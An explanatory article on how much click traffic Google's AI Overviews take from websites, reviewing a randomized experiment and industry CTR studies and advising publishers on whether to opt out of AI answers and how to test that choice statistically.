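To measure how many clicks AI Overviews take from websites, researchers have to compare searches that show an AI Overview with the same searches without one. A click-through rate on citation links, such as Shepard's 0.9%, can't measure that loss.

Google could measure how many clicks AI Overviews take from websites by switching them off for a random sample of its users. Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University ran a similar experiment from outside Google by changing the results page in people's own browsers. They estimate that an AI Overview cuts unpaid clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where it appears. Search-marketing companies often report larger losses, but their methods rely on assumptions that the experiment avoids.

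### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and to install a Chrome extension the researchers had written. The extension checked the past 20 days of browsing for at least 10 visits to Google, 25 different sites and 10 active days. This kept out people who used their computers mainly to answer paid surveys.

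Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 took part, according to PPC Land. The researchers had planned for about 1,500, as they wrote when they registered the study in advance (Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*). The extension assigned each participant at random to one of three groups:

| Group | Participants | What they saw when they searched |
|---|---|---|
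| Control | 396 | Google's usual results, with any AI Overview |
| Hidden | 374 | The same results with the AI Overview removed |
| AI Mode | 295 | AI Mode for every search |

In the hidden group, the extension deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It also recorded when Google had tried to show one, so the researchers could compare searches that triggered an AI Overview in both groups. Over 95% of people in the control and hidden groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so they had little reason to search differently.

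The researchers followed each person for two weeks, ending on 10 February, and counted unpaid clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page. These included clicks on citation links, so the 40% is the net loss after those clicks replaced some of the lost ones.

The first version of the paper came out in April and a revision followed in June. The two differ slightly:

| On searches with an AI Overview to show | April version | June version |
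|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, AI Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per search, AI Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks | 38% | 39.8% |
| Searches without a click, AI Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Searches without a click, AI Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Rise in searches without a click | 33% | 34.5% |

The June version covers 68,089 searches instead of 70,132, and it adds tests of visit quality and types of query. Agarwal (2026) presented its abstract at a seminar in July under the title *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*. The abstract gives the figures that most people now quote, 39.8% and 34.5%, which are both relative changes. Per 100 searches with an AI Overview, websites received 37 clicks instead of 62.

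About 59% of searches had no AI Overview, so the extension changed nothing on them. On those searches, the control group averaged 0.63 clicks per search and the hidden group averaged 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the hidden group weren't simply people who click more.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that people who now saw AI Overviews clicked less than before, and people who no longer saw them clicked more. Sen told the podcaster Eric Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that only about 60% of participants still had the extension by then, but the reversal is hard to explain unless AI Overviews caused it.

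Clicks on ads stayed at about 2 per 100 searches with or without an AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen warn that they could have missed a small change because there were so few ad clicks.

### Where the clicks disappear

The whole loss came from searches with the AI Overview at the top of the page. In those searches, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the AI Overview and 0.60 without it, a fall of 47%. (PPC Land reports the same result as an 88% increase when the AI Overview is removed.) When the AI Overview was further down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Moving every AI Overview down the page might not restore the clicks, though, because Google chooses the position and may put AI Overviews lower for searches where people want a website anyway.

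The highest-ranked regular results lost the most clicks. With an AI Overview at the top of the page, the first result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, the second 0.04 instead of 0.09, and the third 0.02 instead of 0.05. A site ranked eighth got very few clicks even without an AI Overview.

Clicking fell more among people over 37 than among younger people, and more among people who were comfortable using AI tools than among those who weren't. The researchers found no clear difference by sex or race.

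Citation links did little to make up for this. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that these links received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 37 clicks that followed 100 AI Overviews, citation links received about 3 clicks, and clicks elsewhere on the page fell from 62 to 34. If the total also includes clicks from searches without an AI Overview, citation links received about 10, and clicks elsewhere fell to 27. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which uses earlier data from a month of browsing by 900 American adults, reports an even lower rate, with clicks on cited sources in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. All these figures combine every site an AI Overview cites, so most individual sites would get less.

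### The loss across all searches

The 39.8% fall applies only to searches with an AI Overview. The fall in a site's total traffic, or in traffic across the web as a whole, is smaller.

Participants in the control group who stayed for the full two weeks made an average of 98 searches and about 51 clicks to websites. Sixteen of those clicks came from searches with an AI Overview. The group with AI Overviews hidden made 7.6 more clicks on searches that would have shown one, with a 95% range of about 3.6 to 11.5. Adding 7.6 to 51 gives about 59, so AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by roughly 13%. Using averages per search gives about 16%, because the hidden group happened to make slightly fewer searches.

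Similar arithmetic may explain why a study of Wikipedia found a much smaller loss than 40%. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared English articles with the same articles in languages that AI Overviews had presumably not reached. It estimated that the English articles lost about 15% of their traffic, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). That traffic includes many visits that would have come from searches without an AI Overview or from outside Google. Agarwal and Sen point out that something else could have affected English readers over the same months.

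AI Overviews appear on more searches now than during the experiment, when they appeared on 41%. If they appeared on 60% and had the same effect on each search, the loss of clicks across all searches would be about 24%. But the effect may not be the same, because the researchers found a clear loss only for informational searches. These made up 71% of all searches in the experiment and more than 90% of those with AI Overviews. AI Overviews appeared on 53% of informational searches, 15% of navigational ones and 6% of transactional ones. The researchers had too few navigational and transactional searches to tell a small loss from none.

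Much of the growth in AI Overviews in September was in searches for brands. Someone who types a company's name to reach its website will probably go there whatever the AI Overview contains, so these new AI Overviews may displace fewer clicks than the ones Agarwal and Sen studied. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment to test this.

### Satisfaction and the quality of visits

AI Overviews might benefit searchers by saving them time, even if websites lose clicks. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants to rate Google Search out of five for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The control and hidden groups both gave average ratings of about 4, with no measurable difference between them.

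Agarwal's explanation to Seufert was that people read whatever is at the top of the page and are just as content to click a link when no answer is there. But he warned that participants answered from memory after two weeks and may have forgotten small conveniences. The questions could at least detect a large change, since people in the AI Mode group rated their overall satisfaction more than a point lower.

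That group also clicked less, at 0.36 clicks per search against 0.53 in the control group, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. Neither result is very informative about people who choose AI Mode, because the extension sent participants there for every search, including when they only wanted to reach their bank's website. Many participants uninstalled the extension or found a way round it. The researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory.

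The June version also compares what people did after clicking. About four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without further action. These rates, and the time people spent on the site, were much the same in both groups. So the clicks that AI Overviews displaced seem to have been about as good as the ones that remained.

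### What the experiment leaves open

Everyone in the experiment used Chrome on a desktop computer, whereas most Google searches take place on phones. An AI Overview fills more of a phone's screen, which could make the loss of clicks larger, but people may also search for different reasons on phones. The participants were fairly heavy internet users who take part in paid research. This affects whom the result applies to, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because participants were assigned to groups at random.

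The AI Overviews studied were also from January and February 2026. Google has since changed how it displays links and now expands some answers automatically. People may learn to scroll past AI Overviews, as Sen suggested to Seufert, or they may come to rely on them more.

Hiding an AI Overview is slightly different from Google never making one, because Google might otherwise fill the space with something else, such as a featured snippet (a passage quoted from one page above the regular results). Some searchers would stop at that too, and websites would then recover fewer than 25 clicks per 100 searches.

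The experiment also couldn't measure how AI Overviews might change what publishers produce, because Google kept showing them to almost everyone else and participants in both groups could visit the same pages. If lost traffic leads publishers to write less, the eventual loss of visits could be larger than a two-week test can detect, and searchers might also end up less satisfied.

### Rebuilding the 58% estimate

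The most quoted figure from outside academia is that AI Overviews reduce clicks on the top result by 58%. Law (2026), in *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, calculated it for Ahrefs from 300,000 keywords. Half of them had an AI Overview in December 2025. The other half were informational keywords without one. Law compared the average desktop CTR of the top position with its level in December 2023, before AI Overviews launched:

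| Keywords | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% | −49% |
| With an AI Overview by 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% | −78% |

The CTR fell by almost half even without AI Overviews, so Law doesn't blame them for the whole 78%. He assumes that the second group would otherwise have fallen by the same proportion as the first:

Expected CTR = 7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) ≈ 3.7%

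The actual CTR was about 1.6%, which is 58% lower.

By Law's figures, of every 100 clicks that a top-ranking page got in 2023, about 30 were lost because of AI Overviews, 49 were lost for reasons that also affected keywords without AI Overviews, and 22 remained (the numbers add up to 101 because of rounding). Law writes that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks that such a page could historically earn, but the 58% is a share of the 51 clicks that would have been left without AI Overviews, not of the original 100.

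The estimate assumes that, without AI Overviews, the CTR of both groups would have changed by the same percentage. But Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and it may choose questions that a short answer can settle. People may have started asking chatbots those questions too. If the CTR of searches with AI Overviews would have fallen by 60% anyway, instead of 49%, the loss due to AI Overviews would be 46%.

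Another weakness of Law's data is that it comes from Search Console, which counts a page that ranks seventh as first if it also has a citation link in an AI Overview at the top. People seldom click citation links, so these pages lower the average CTR for first position even if people click the first regular result as often as before. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the extension recorded where each result actually was, and clicks on the first result fell by 48%.

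Other estimates for the top position are similar. Advanced Web Ranking's *Google Organic CTR Study*, which also uses Search Console data, puts the typical reduction at about half. In Germany, the search-software company SISTRIX found that the click-through rate fell from 27% to 11%, a 59% drop, according to PPC Land. With the experiment as a check, a loss of about half seems a fair estimate for a top-ranking page below an AI Overview on desktop. Law's method gives smaller losses for lower positions, from 51% in second to 19% in tenth.

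A more recent figure is much harder to interpret. *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026* (Goodwin, 30 November 2026) reported that the CTR of the top position had fallen by 88% on desktop but only 3% on mobile. On desktop, the second position now has a higher CTR than the first. An AI Overview at the top of the page should take clicks from both results, so that alone doesn't explain why the second overtook the first.

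The way Google numbers positions might explain the drop in CTR for first position, if the study relies on Search Console. Suppose a top regular result has 1,000 impressions and a CTR of 20%. Google then also starts counting citation links as first position, and they have 3,000 impressions and a CTR of 1%. The CTR for first position drops from 20% to under 6%, although the regular result still gets its 200 clicks. This wouldn't explain why the CTR on mobile hardly changed. But if the top result on mobile did keep almost all its clicks, losses measured on desktop, including the 39.8% and the 58%, shouldn't be applied to phones.

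### A different 0.9%

Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and contains another 0.9% that readers could easily confuse with Shepard's. For informational queries in 2025, the agency found these average CTRs for a brand's unpaid links:

| Results page | Brand's CTR |
|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 3.35% |
| AI Overview that cites the brand | 2.07% |
| AI Overview that doesn't cite the brand | 0.94% |

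Shepard's 0.9% is the CTR of citation links, while Seer's 0.94% is the CTR of brands that had no citation link, so all of those clicks were on something else. In *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery*, Goodwin wrongly describes another of Seer's figures as the click-through rate "on Google's AI Overviews". It is the CTR of unpaid results on searches that show an AI Overview.

Seer reports that cited brands get 120% more clicks per impression than uncited ones. Most of that gap comes from a single client, which supplied 47% of the uncited impressions and had a click-through rate of 0.20%. Without that client, the uncited rate is 1.61% and the advantage falls to about 29%. Seer acknowledges that the remaining advantage may only reflect how well known the cited brands are.

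The three rates also don't measure how many clicks AI Overviews take from websites. The queries that get an AI Overview differ from those that don't, and Seer labels each query by its latest results page, even for months when that page may have looked different. Law's method avoids some of these problems by comparing each group with its own past. Applied to Seer's monthly rates for all queries, starting in January 2025, it gives a loss of 64% by December 2025 but only 47% by February 2026. Neither number is reliable, because some of the queries probably had an AI Overview at the start, but a change of 17 percentage points in two months is a good reason not to treat any one month's estimate as permanent.

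Seer's figures for cited brands also show how a CTR can collapse without any loss of visitors:

| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15.8 million | 398,798 | 2.52% |
| October | 33.1 million | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39.5 million | 301,783 | 0.76% |

Between September and October, the CTR halved, but the brands got slightly more clicks because their links appeared twice as often. Seer doesn't know whether the brands had earned more citations or Google had changed how it picks sources. An owner who watched only the CTR would have thought in October that clicks were falling, but they didn't fall until November, when the brands lost about a quarter of them.

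### Searches that end without a click

SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) covers all searches, with or without an AI Overview. The audience-research company found that 68.01% of US Google searches between January and April ended without a click, up from 60.45% in 2024. This includes searches that people gave up on and replaced with another. According to Search Engine Roundtable, 276 of every 1,000 searches led to a click to the open web, meaning sites that Google doesn't own and that hadn't paid for an ad.

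SparkToro thinks AI Overviews almost certainly caused the recent rise in the share of searches without a click, and the experiment suggests that they could have. Where AI Overviews appeared in the experiment, they raised that share by 19 points. If they appear on a little over 20% of all searches, which is SparkToro's figure, that adds about 4 points to the overall share. If they appear on 41%, as Agarwal and Sen observed, it adds about 8 points, which is more than the whole rise.

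The rise is uncertain, however, because the two figures come from different panels. The 2024 figure comes from people whose browsing the company Datos tracks, and the 2026 figure comes from a panel run by Similarweb. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". The difference between panels may be larger than the change over time. Search Engine Journal reported that Datos found 40% of US searches sent a click to the open web in June 2026, 12 points above the Similarweb figure for the start of the year.

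The 2026 level also depends on SparkToro's choices. It assumed that two-thirds of searches were on mobile and treated ten seconds without activity as the end of a mobile search. It left out Google's mobile app, where it expects even fewer clicks.

### Google's claims

Google disputes that AI has taken much traffic from websites. In August 2025, Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that the average click had improved in quality and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" than a year earlier. She uses that term for visits from which people don't quickly click back. In July 2026, her colleague Nick Fox said that Google's AI features were sending websites billions of clicks a week, according to Search Engine Roundtable.

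Total clicks can remain stable even if searches with an AI Overview lose 40% of their clicks. As Search Engine Journal points out, total clicks are the number of searches multiplied by the clicks per search. If AI Overviews cut clicks across all searches by 13% to 16%, Google would need 15% to 19% more searches to keep total clicks level. Reid says that people are searching more. But websites would still get fewer clicks than the same number of searches would have brought without AI Overviews.

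Google's defence would be stronger if AI Overviews caused the extra searches. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of that, though their estimate is imprecise. The group with AI Overviews hidden made 5 fewer searches in two weeks, with a 95% range from 22 fewer to 12 more. A drop of about 22 searches would matter a great deal. Even so, this group made more clicks in total on the affected searches, and that total already reflects any difference in how often people searched. A two-week study can't measure a habit that builds up over years.

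The study gives less support to Reid's claim that AI Overviews mostly absorb shallow visits, in which someone would have glanced at a page and left. If that were so, the extra clicks in the hidden group should have ended quickly more often than the rest. Suppose the 25 extra clicks were twice as likely as the other 37 to end within ten seconds, at 36% instead of 18%. About 25% of all clicks in the hidden group would then have ended that quickly. Agarwal and Sen recorded thousands of clicks in each group and found that about 18% did in both.

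Google may be measuring something different from the researchers, who couldn't see whether visitors bought anything and had too few clicks on citation links to judge those separately. Clicks from inside AI Overviews could be unusually valuable, as Google has also claimed, even if the displaced clicks were ordinary. But they would have to be very valuable to make up for the lost clicks, because websites in the experiment had a net loss of between two and eight clicks for every click on a citation link.

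Fox's figure of billions of clicks a week doesn't show whether websites gain or lose clicks overall, because it counts the clicks that AI features send and leaves out the ones they displace. Search Engine Roundtable noted that Fox didn't claim websites get more clicks than they did before AI Overviews. Google could send billions of clicks a week and still send fewer than it used to.

Google could resolve most of these questions with data it has not published. Reid did not say how many searches or clicks there were in total, or how often people return to the results page. Agarwal assumes that Google has run its own version of the experiment on millions of users. Such an experiment would cover phones, ads and purchases, which a study of a thousand people with a Chrome extension could not.

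## Deciding whether to opt out, and testing the decision

When a site opts out, its citation links disappear but the AI Overview stays. Searchers still find an answer at the top of the page, so the site doesn't regain the clicks it lost to the overview. Websites gained 25 clicks per 100 searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment because it removed the whole AI Overview, which a single site can't do by opting out. Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket that an opt-out may therefore leave the main economic problem unsolved.

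### One site leaving, or many

If many sites opted out together, Google might struggle to write a useful answer. Suppose five sites compete for 1,000 searches that show an AI Overview. At roughly the rates in the experiment, they would share 30 clicks on citation links and 340 on regular results, or 620 clicks without the AI Overview. Suppose also that Google shows the AI Overview as long as one of the sites stays in, and that people who would have clicked a citation link to a site that opted out click another citation link instead.

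| Sites that leave | Clicks for each site that leaves | Clicks for each site that stays |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74 |
| One | 68 | 75.5 |
| Four | 68 | 98 |
| All five, so no AI Overview | 124 | – |

All five sites do best if they leave together, but the first to leave loses 6 clicks to its competitors and gets them back only if every other site follows. In practice, Google can usually choose from far more than five sources, so the result in the last row may not be achievable for most searches. A publisher with information nobody else has is in a better position, because its departure alone could make the answer worse.

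No mass withdrawal has happened, so there is no direct evidence of what one would do. Agarwal and Sen mention a conjecture that AI answers would get worse if good publishers withheld their content. Even then, searchers might not notice, or might notice and still not click more.

Earlier disputes over Google News are a poor guide to the effects of opting out, because Google News mainly sent readers to articles, whereas an AI Overview often replaces the visit. In those disputes, news sites lost visits when Google News closed in Spain and when Google stopped showing snippets from German publishers that had withheld consent, according to studies cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

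### Who has left so far

Almost no sites seem to have opted out in the first eleven weeks after the control became available worldwide on 31 August. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu used archived US results pages for 129,000 keywords to look for sites that still ranked in the top ten but that Google had stopped citing. The study focused on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI crawlers, as these seemed the most likely to opt out.

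After a week, Google was still citing at least 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites with enough data to check. By mid-November, the share of sites without citations had not risen. Liu also compared the blockers with sites that block no AI crawlers, following the same sites on the same keywords. If many blockers had opted out, their citation rate should have fallen relative to that of the other sites, but for the typical blocker it rose by about one percentage point.

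Of 423 larger blockers that Liu could follow individually, only Reuters disappeared from AI Overviews. Google cited Reuters on half of the pages where it ranked in September, but on none of the 108 where it ranked between 2 and 19 November. Its regular listings kept their snippets, which fits an opt-out, but Reuters hasn't said whether it used the setting. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reported that Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital, had said in June that the company would evaluate the choice, "probably testing as well".

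Even Penske Media and Chegg, which sued Google over AI Overviews, had not withdrawn their sites. Yet in a June poll of more than 350 people in search marketing, reported by Digital Applied, 33.2% said they planned to block Google from using their content in AI features, while 41.9% did not and 24.9% were undecided.

Liu's method could miss a trial of a few weeks, or an opt-out that covered only part of a site. The data also ends before Google released click figures. Publishers may also need more time. Liu estimates that only 20% to 28% of the much-cited sites that block Google-Extended today did so in its first 30 days.

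Several publishers said they were waiting. Chris Dicker, whose company owns Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" until they could see how much traffic was at stake, Abu-Fadel reported in November. Dicker also expected the figures to arrive close to Black Friday, a bad time for a shopping site to experiment. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group said the company had not yet tested the control.

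Shepard's is still the only confirmed test. Liu searched the trade press on 22 November and found no other named publisher that said it had used the setting. NewzDash planned to test what happens to Top Stories but doesn't appear to have published a result.

### Reasons to leave and reasons to stay

A publisher might accept a loss of clicks to bargain with Google. Liu argues that the threat to withhold content used to be empty because carrying it out meant losing search traffic. The threat is now credible, and it gives more leverage to publishers that negotiate together than to a single publisher that other sites could replace.

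Opting out could also cost a publisher money. Liu cites trade press reports that Google pays roughly 100 invited publishers for material used in its AI answers. According to Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*, Google has threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opt out. A publisher that hopes to be paid may therefore do better by threatening to opt out than by doing it.

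Agarwal and Sen point out that licence payments can make up for lost advertising revenue but not for the direct relationship with readers that visits bring, and that small publishers have little power to negotiate.

Digital Applied thinks subscription publishers have the best case for opting out, because a summary can replace the visit that would have led someone to subscribe. This is convincing for exclusive reporting or specialist data, but less so for a story that many other newspapers have covered, since Google can summarise their coverage instead.

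Some site owners may want to opt out because Google gets their prices wrong or attributes claims to them that they never made. Opting out would stop Google from misreading their pages in AI answers. But Google could still take the price from someone else's page, which may be older, and the owner's correct page would no longer be among the sources.

The usual argument for staying is that a competitor will take the site's place, as Search Engine Land warns. Being cited also puts a brand in front of people who don't click. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still matters to be "on the surfaces where users are". Some of the people who advise staying sell help with appearing in AI answers. Search Engine Journal quotes one of them, Rahul Jain of the marketing company Noble, as saying that opting out will hurt most publishers more than it helps.

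Publishers also disagree about how their decision to stay will be interpreted. Stuart Forrest, formerly of the publisher Bauer Media, fears that Google will use low take-up as proof that publishers are happy with AI search, Digiday reported. Liu's findings don't support that conclusion, since sites may stay because a site that opts out alone achieves little. Regulators are still gathering views. The European Commission asked publishers about the opt-out in a questionnaire due back on 28 August, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google opened the setting to every site three days after that deadline, so many respondents had probably never been able to use it.

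### Estimating the cost

A site owner can start by adding up the clicks Google has recorded from AI features in Search and Discover. Wilson-Beales describes this total as the traffic put at risk by opting out, not the traffic that would be lost, because some readers would arrive through regular results instead.

The owner next estimates how many people would switch to the site's regular result. They can switch only if the site has a regular result they're likely to see, so the share should be higher for pages that rank first than for pages that rank ninth. The owner then adds any other clicks at risk and multiplies the total by the value of a visit.

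News publishers that opt out could also lose clicks from Top Stories. In NewzDash's data, Google put the Top Stories row inside the AI Overview in 15.5% of the tracked US results that had one, and 17.46% in the UK, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (2026). The row never appeared both inside and outside the AI Overview at once, so an excluded publisher might have no other Top Stories row to appear in. Google hasn't confirmed that opting out removes a site from the row.

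Each month, a hypothetical British regional newspaper gets 100,000 clicks from Google Search, including 12,000 from AI answers. It gets another 3,000 from AI features in Discover, for a total of 15,000 exposed clicks. It estimates that 20,000 of its other Search clicks come from Top Stories.

| Each month | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed clicks | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share that would move to regular results | 40% | 10% |
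| Exposed clicks lost | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| Regular clicks lost with a halo effect | 0 | 2,000 |
| Top Stories clicks lost | 0 | 3,500 |
| Total clicks lost | 9,000 | 19,000 |
| Value of a visit | £0.02 | £0.05 |
| Cost of opting out | £180 | £950 |

The shares of 40% and 10% are guesses. The high estimate applies Shepard's 2.3% halo effect to the 88,000 Search clicks from outside AI answers, and NewzDash's 17.46% to the Top Stories clicks. These additions bring the high estimate above the number of exposed clicks. The low estimate excludes Top Stories because Google may keep those headlines or already count their clicks in the AI report.

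If opting out would help the newspaper win a licence worth £2,000 a month, it should opt out even on the high estimate, but a benefit of £50 would be too small even on the low one. At £500, the decision depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, so the newspaper needs better numbers.

The newspaper could start by estimating the value of a visit, because this contributes more to the gap than the number of clicks and the newspaper can estimate it from its own records. If one visit in 1,000 leads to a subscription worth £60, for example, subscriptions alone make the average visit worth 6p. If the newspaper also finds that its recipes bring in most of the AI clicks and its opinion columns hardly any, it could exclude only the columns.

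### Designing a better test

A test can replace the guesses about how many clicks would move. It should avoid the main weakness of Shepard's test, which was that anything else that changed during its single 28-day break could affect the result.

Liu gives the dates of that break as 1 to 29 September, and Google's choice of sources changed around then. For keywords that Liu could track throughout, the citation rate across all sites fell by 4.2 percentage points in the first week after 31 August, but by November it was 3.5 points above its starting level. Amazon's rate fell from 60% to 25% in that first week, and eBay's and Home Depot's fell about as far. An owner who opted out that week and looked only at their own site could have mistaken such changes for effects of the opt-out.

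Using several on and off periods makes it less likely that a trend will be mistaken for an effect of opting out. In the order on, off, off, on, a steady trend cancels out. If clicks rise by 50 each period for unrelated reasons, from 1,000 to 1,050, 1,100 and 1,150, the on periods and the off periods both average 1,075. Comparing only the first two periods would make it look as if opting out had raised clicks by 5%.

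Each period should last a whole number of weeks. Google may take a few days to act on a change, so the owner could run four periods of four weeks and ignore the first week of each. That leaves six weeks of data for each setting.

A similar section or site that stays in AI answers throughout can serve as a control. Search Engine Journal advises trying the exclusion on one section first, which also limits any damage. Suppose clicks to the newspaper's recipes fall by 12% in the off periods while clicks to its gardening pages fall by 4%. The exclusion's estimated effect is then a loss of about 8% of recipe clicks (1 − 0.88 ÷ 0.96). The two sections should rarely appear for the same searches, because Google might replace an excluded recipe with a gardening page about the same vegetable, which would increase the control's clicks.

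Before starting, the owner should write down the dates, the control, the main outcome and how large a loss would change their mind. The main outcome would normally be total clicks from Google Search to the tested section. Someone who checks 20 outcomes afterwards can expect about one to look significant by chance, even if opting out did nothing.

The recorded AI clicks then allow the owner to see where the loss came from. These invented totals are for equal lengths of time:

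| | Site in AI answers | Site out of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total clicks | 10,000 | 8,900 |
| Recorded AI clicks | 1,500 | 0 |
| Regular clicks | 8,500 | 8,900 |

The site had 1,500 exposed clicks but lost only 1,100, because regular clicks rose by 400. That increase already accounts for any regular clicks lost with the halo effect, so it can replace both the switching share and the halo estimate in the earlier table. If regular clicks had instead fallen by 200, to 8,300, the site would have lost 1,700 clicks, more than it had exposed.

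### How many clicks a test needs

A rough rule follows from the Poisson assumption used earlier to judge Shepard's estimate. Suppose a site gets *N* clicks with AI answers on and opting out changes that by a proportion *d*. The difference between the two counts is *dN*, and its standard error is about √(2*N*). For an 80% chance of getting a result that is significant at the 95% level, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

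dN = 2.8 × √(2N), so N ≈ 16 ÷ d²

*N* is the number of clicks needed in all the on periods together, and again in all the off periods.

| Change to detect | Clicks needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 20% | 400 |
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 5% | 6,400 |
| 2.3% | About 30,000 |
| 1% | 160,000 |

Testing for Shepard's halo effect takes 30,000 clicks, about twice the 14,500 given earlier, because a test with 14,500 would fail to reach significance about half the time if the true effect were 2.3%. At 23 regular clicks a day, Shepard's site would have to stay out of AI answers for about three and a half years to collect 30,000.

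The rule assumes that people click independently, that the on and off periods are equally long, and that nothing else changes between them. Real traffic is less regular, so if a site's weekly clicks vary more than a Poisson distribution would predict, the owner should multiply the requirement by the variance of the weekly totals divided by their average.

For a large site, week-to-week variation in clicks can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the newspaper averages 25,000 Search clicks a week, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The variance is then 4 million, or 160 times the average. To detect a 7% fall, the newspaper would need about 520,000 clicks in each period, instead of the 3,300 it would need if the variance equaled the average. That would take 21 weeks with the opt-out and 21 weeks without it.

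A good control can make the required time much shorter, because the same news events and Google updates affect both sections. If comparing with the control reduced the unexplained variation to 500 clicks a week, the required time would fall to a sixteenth, or less than a week and a half on each side. Running the full twelve weeks would still be sensible, since one unusual week could decide the result of a shorter test.

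A control adds chance variation. The basic requirement doubles to 32 ÷ *d*² if the control gets as many clicks as the tested section, but rises only to 20 ÷ *d*² if it gets four times as many.

### Signs that a test has failed

Some problems mean that the owner should discard the result or run the test again:

- **AI impressions don't fall almost to zero in the off periods, or don't return afterwards.** The owner may have excluded the wrong address, or a setting on a smaller property may have overridden the main one. In October, Google added an explanation of when this happens, as noted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*.
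- **The control changes when the tested section does.** If gardening clicks jump whenever the recipes opt out, readers or citations are probably moving between the two.
- **One period accounts for the whole effect.** If clicks fell in the first off period but not in the second, a Google update or a popular article is a likelier cause than the opt-out.
- **The owner stopped early because the numbers looked good or bad.** Chance differences are often large in the first few weeks, so this makes a false result more likely.

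A worse average position in the off periods isn't one of these signs, because losing citation links can cause that on its own.

A test that works properly can also be inconclusive. If the 95% range for the change in clicks runs from a loss of 12% to a gain of 3%, the result isn't statistically significant, but the newspaper could still be losing nearly an eighth of its search traffic. It should extend the test or base its decision on the 12% loss.
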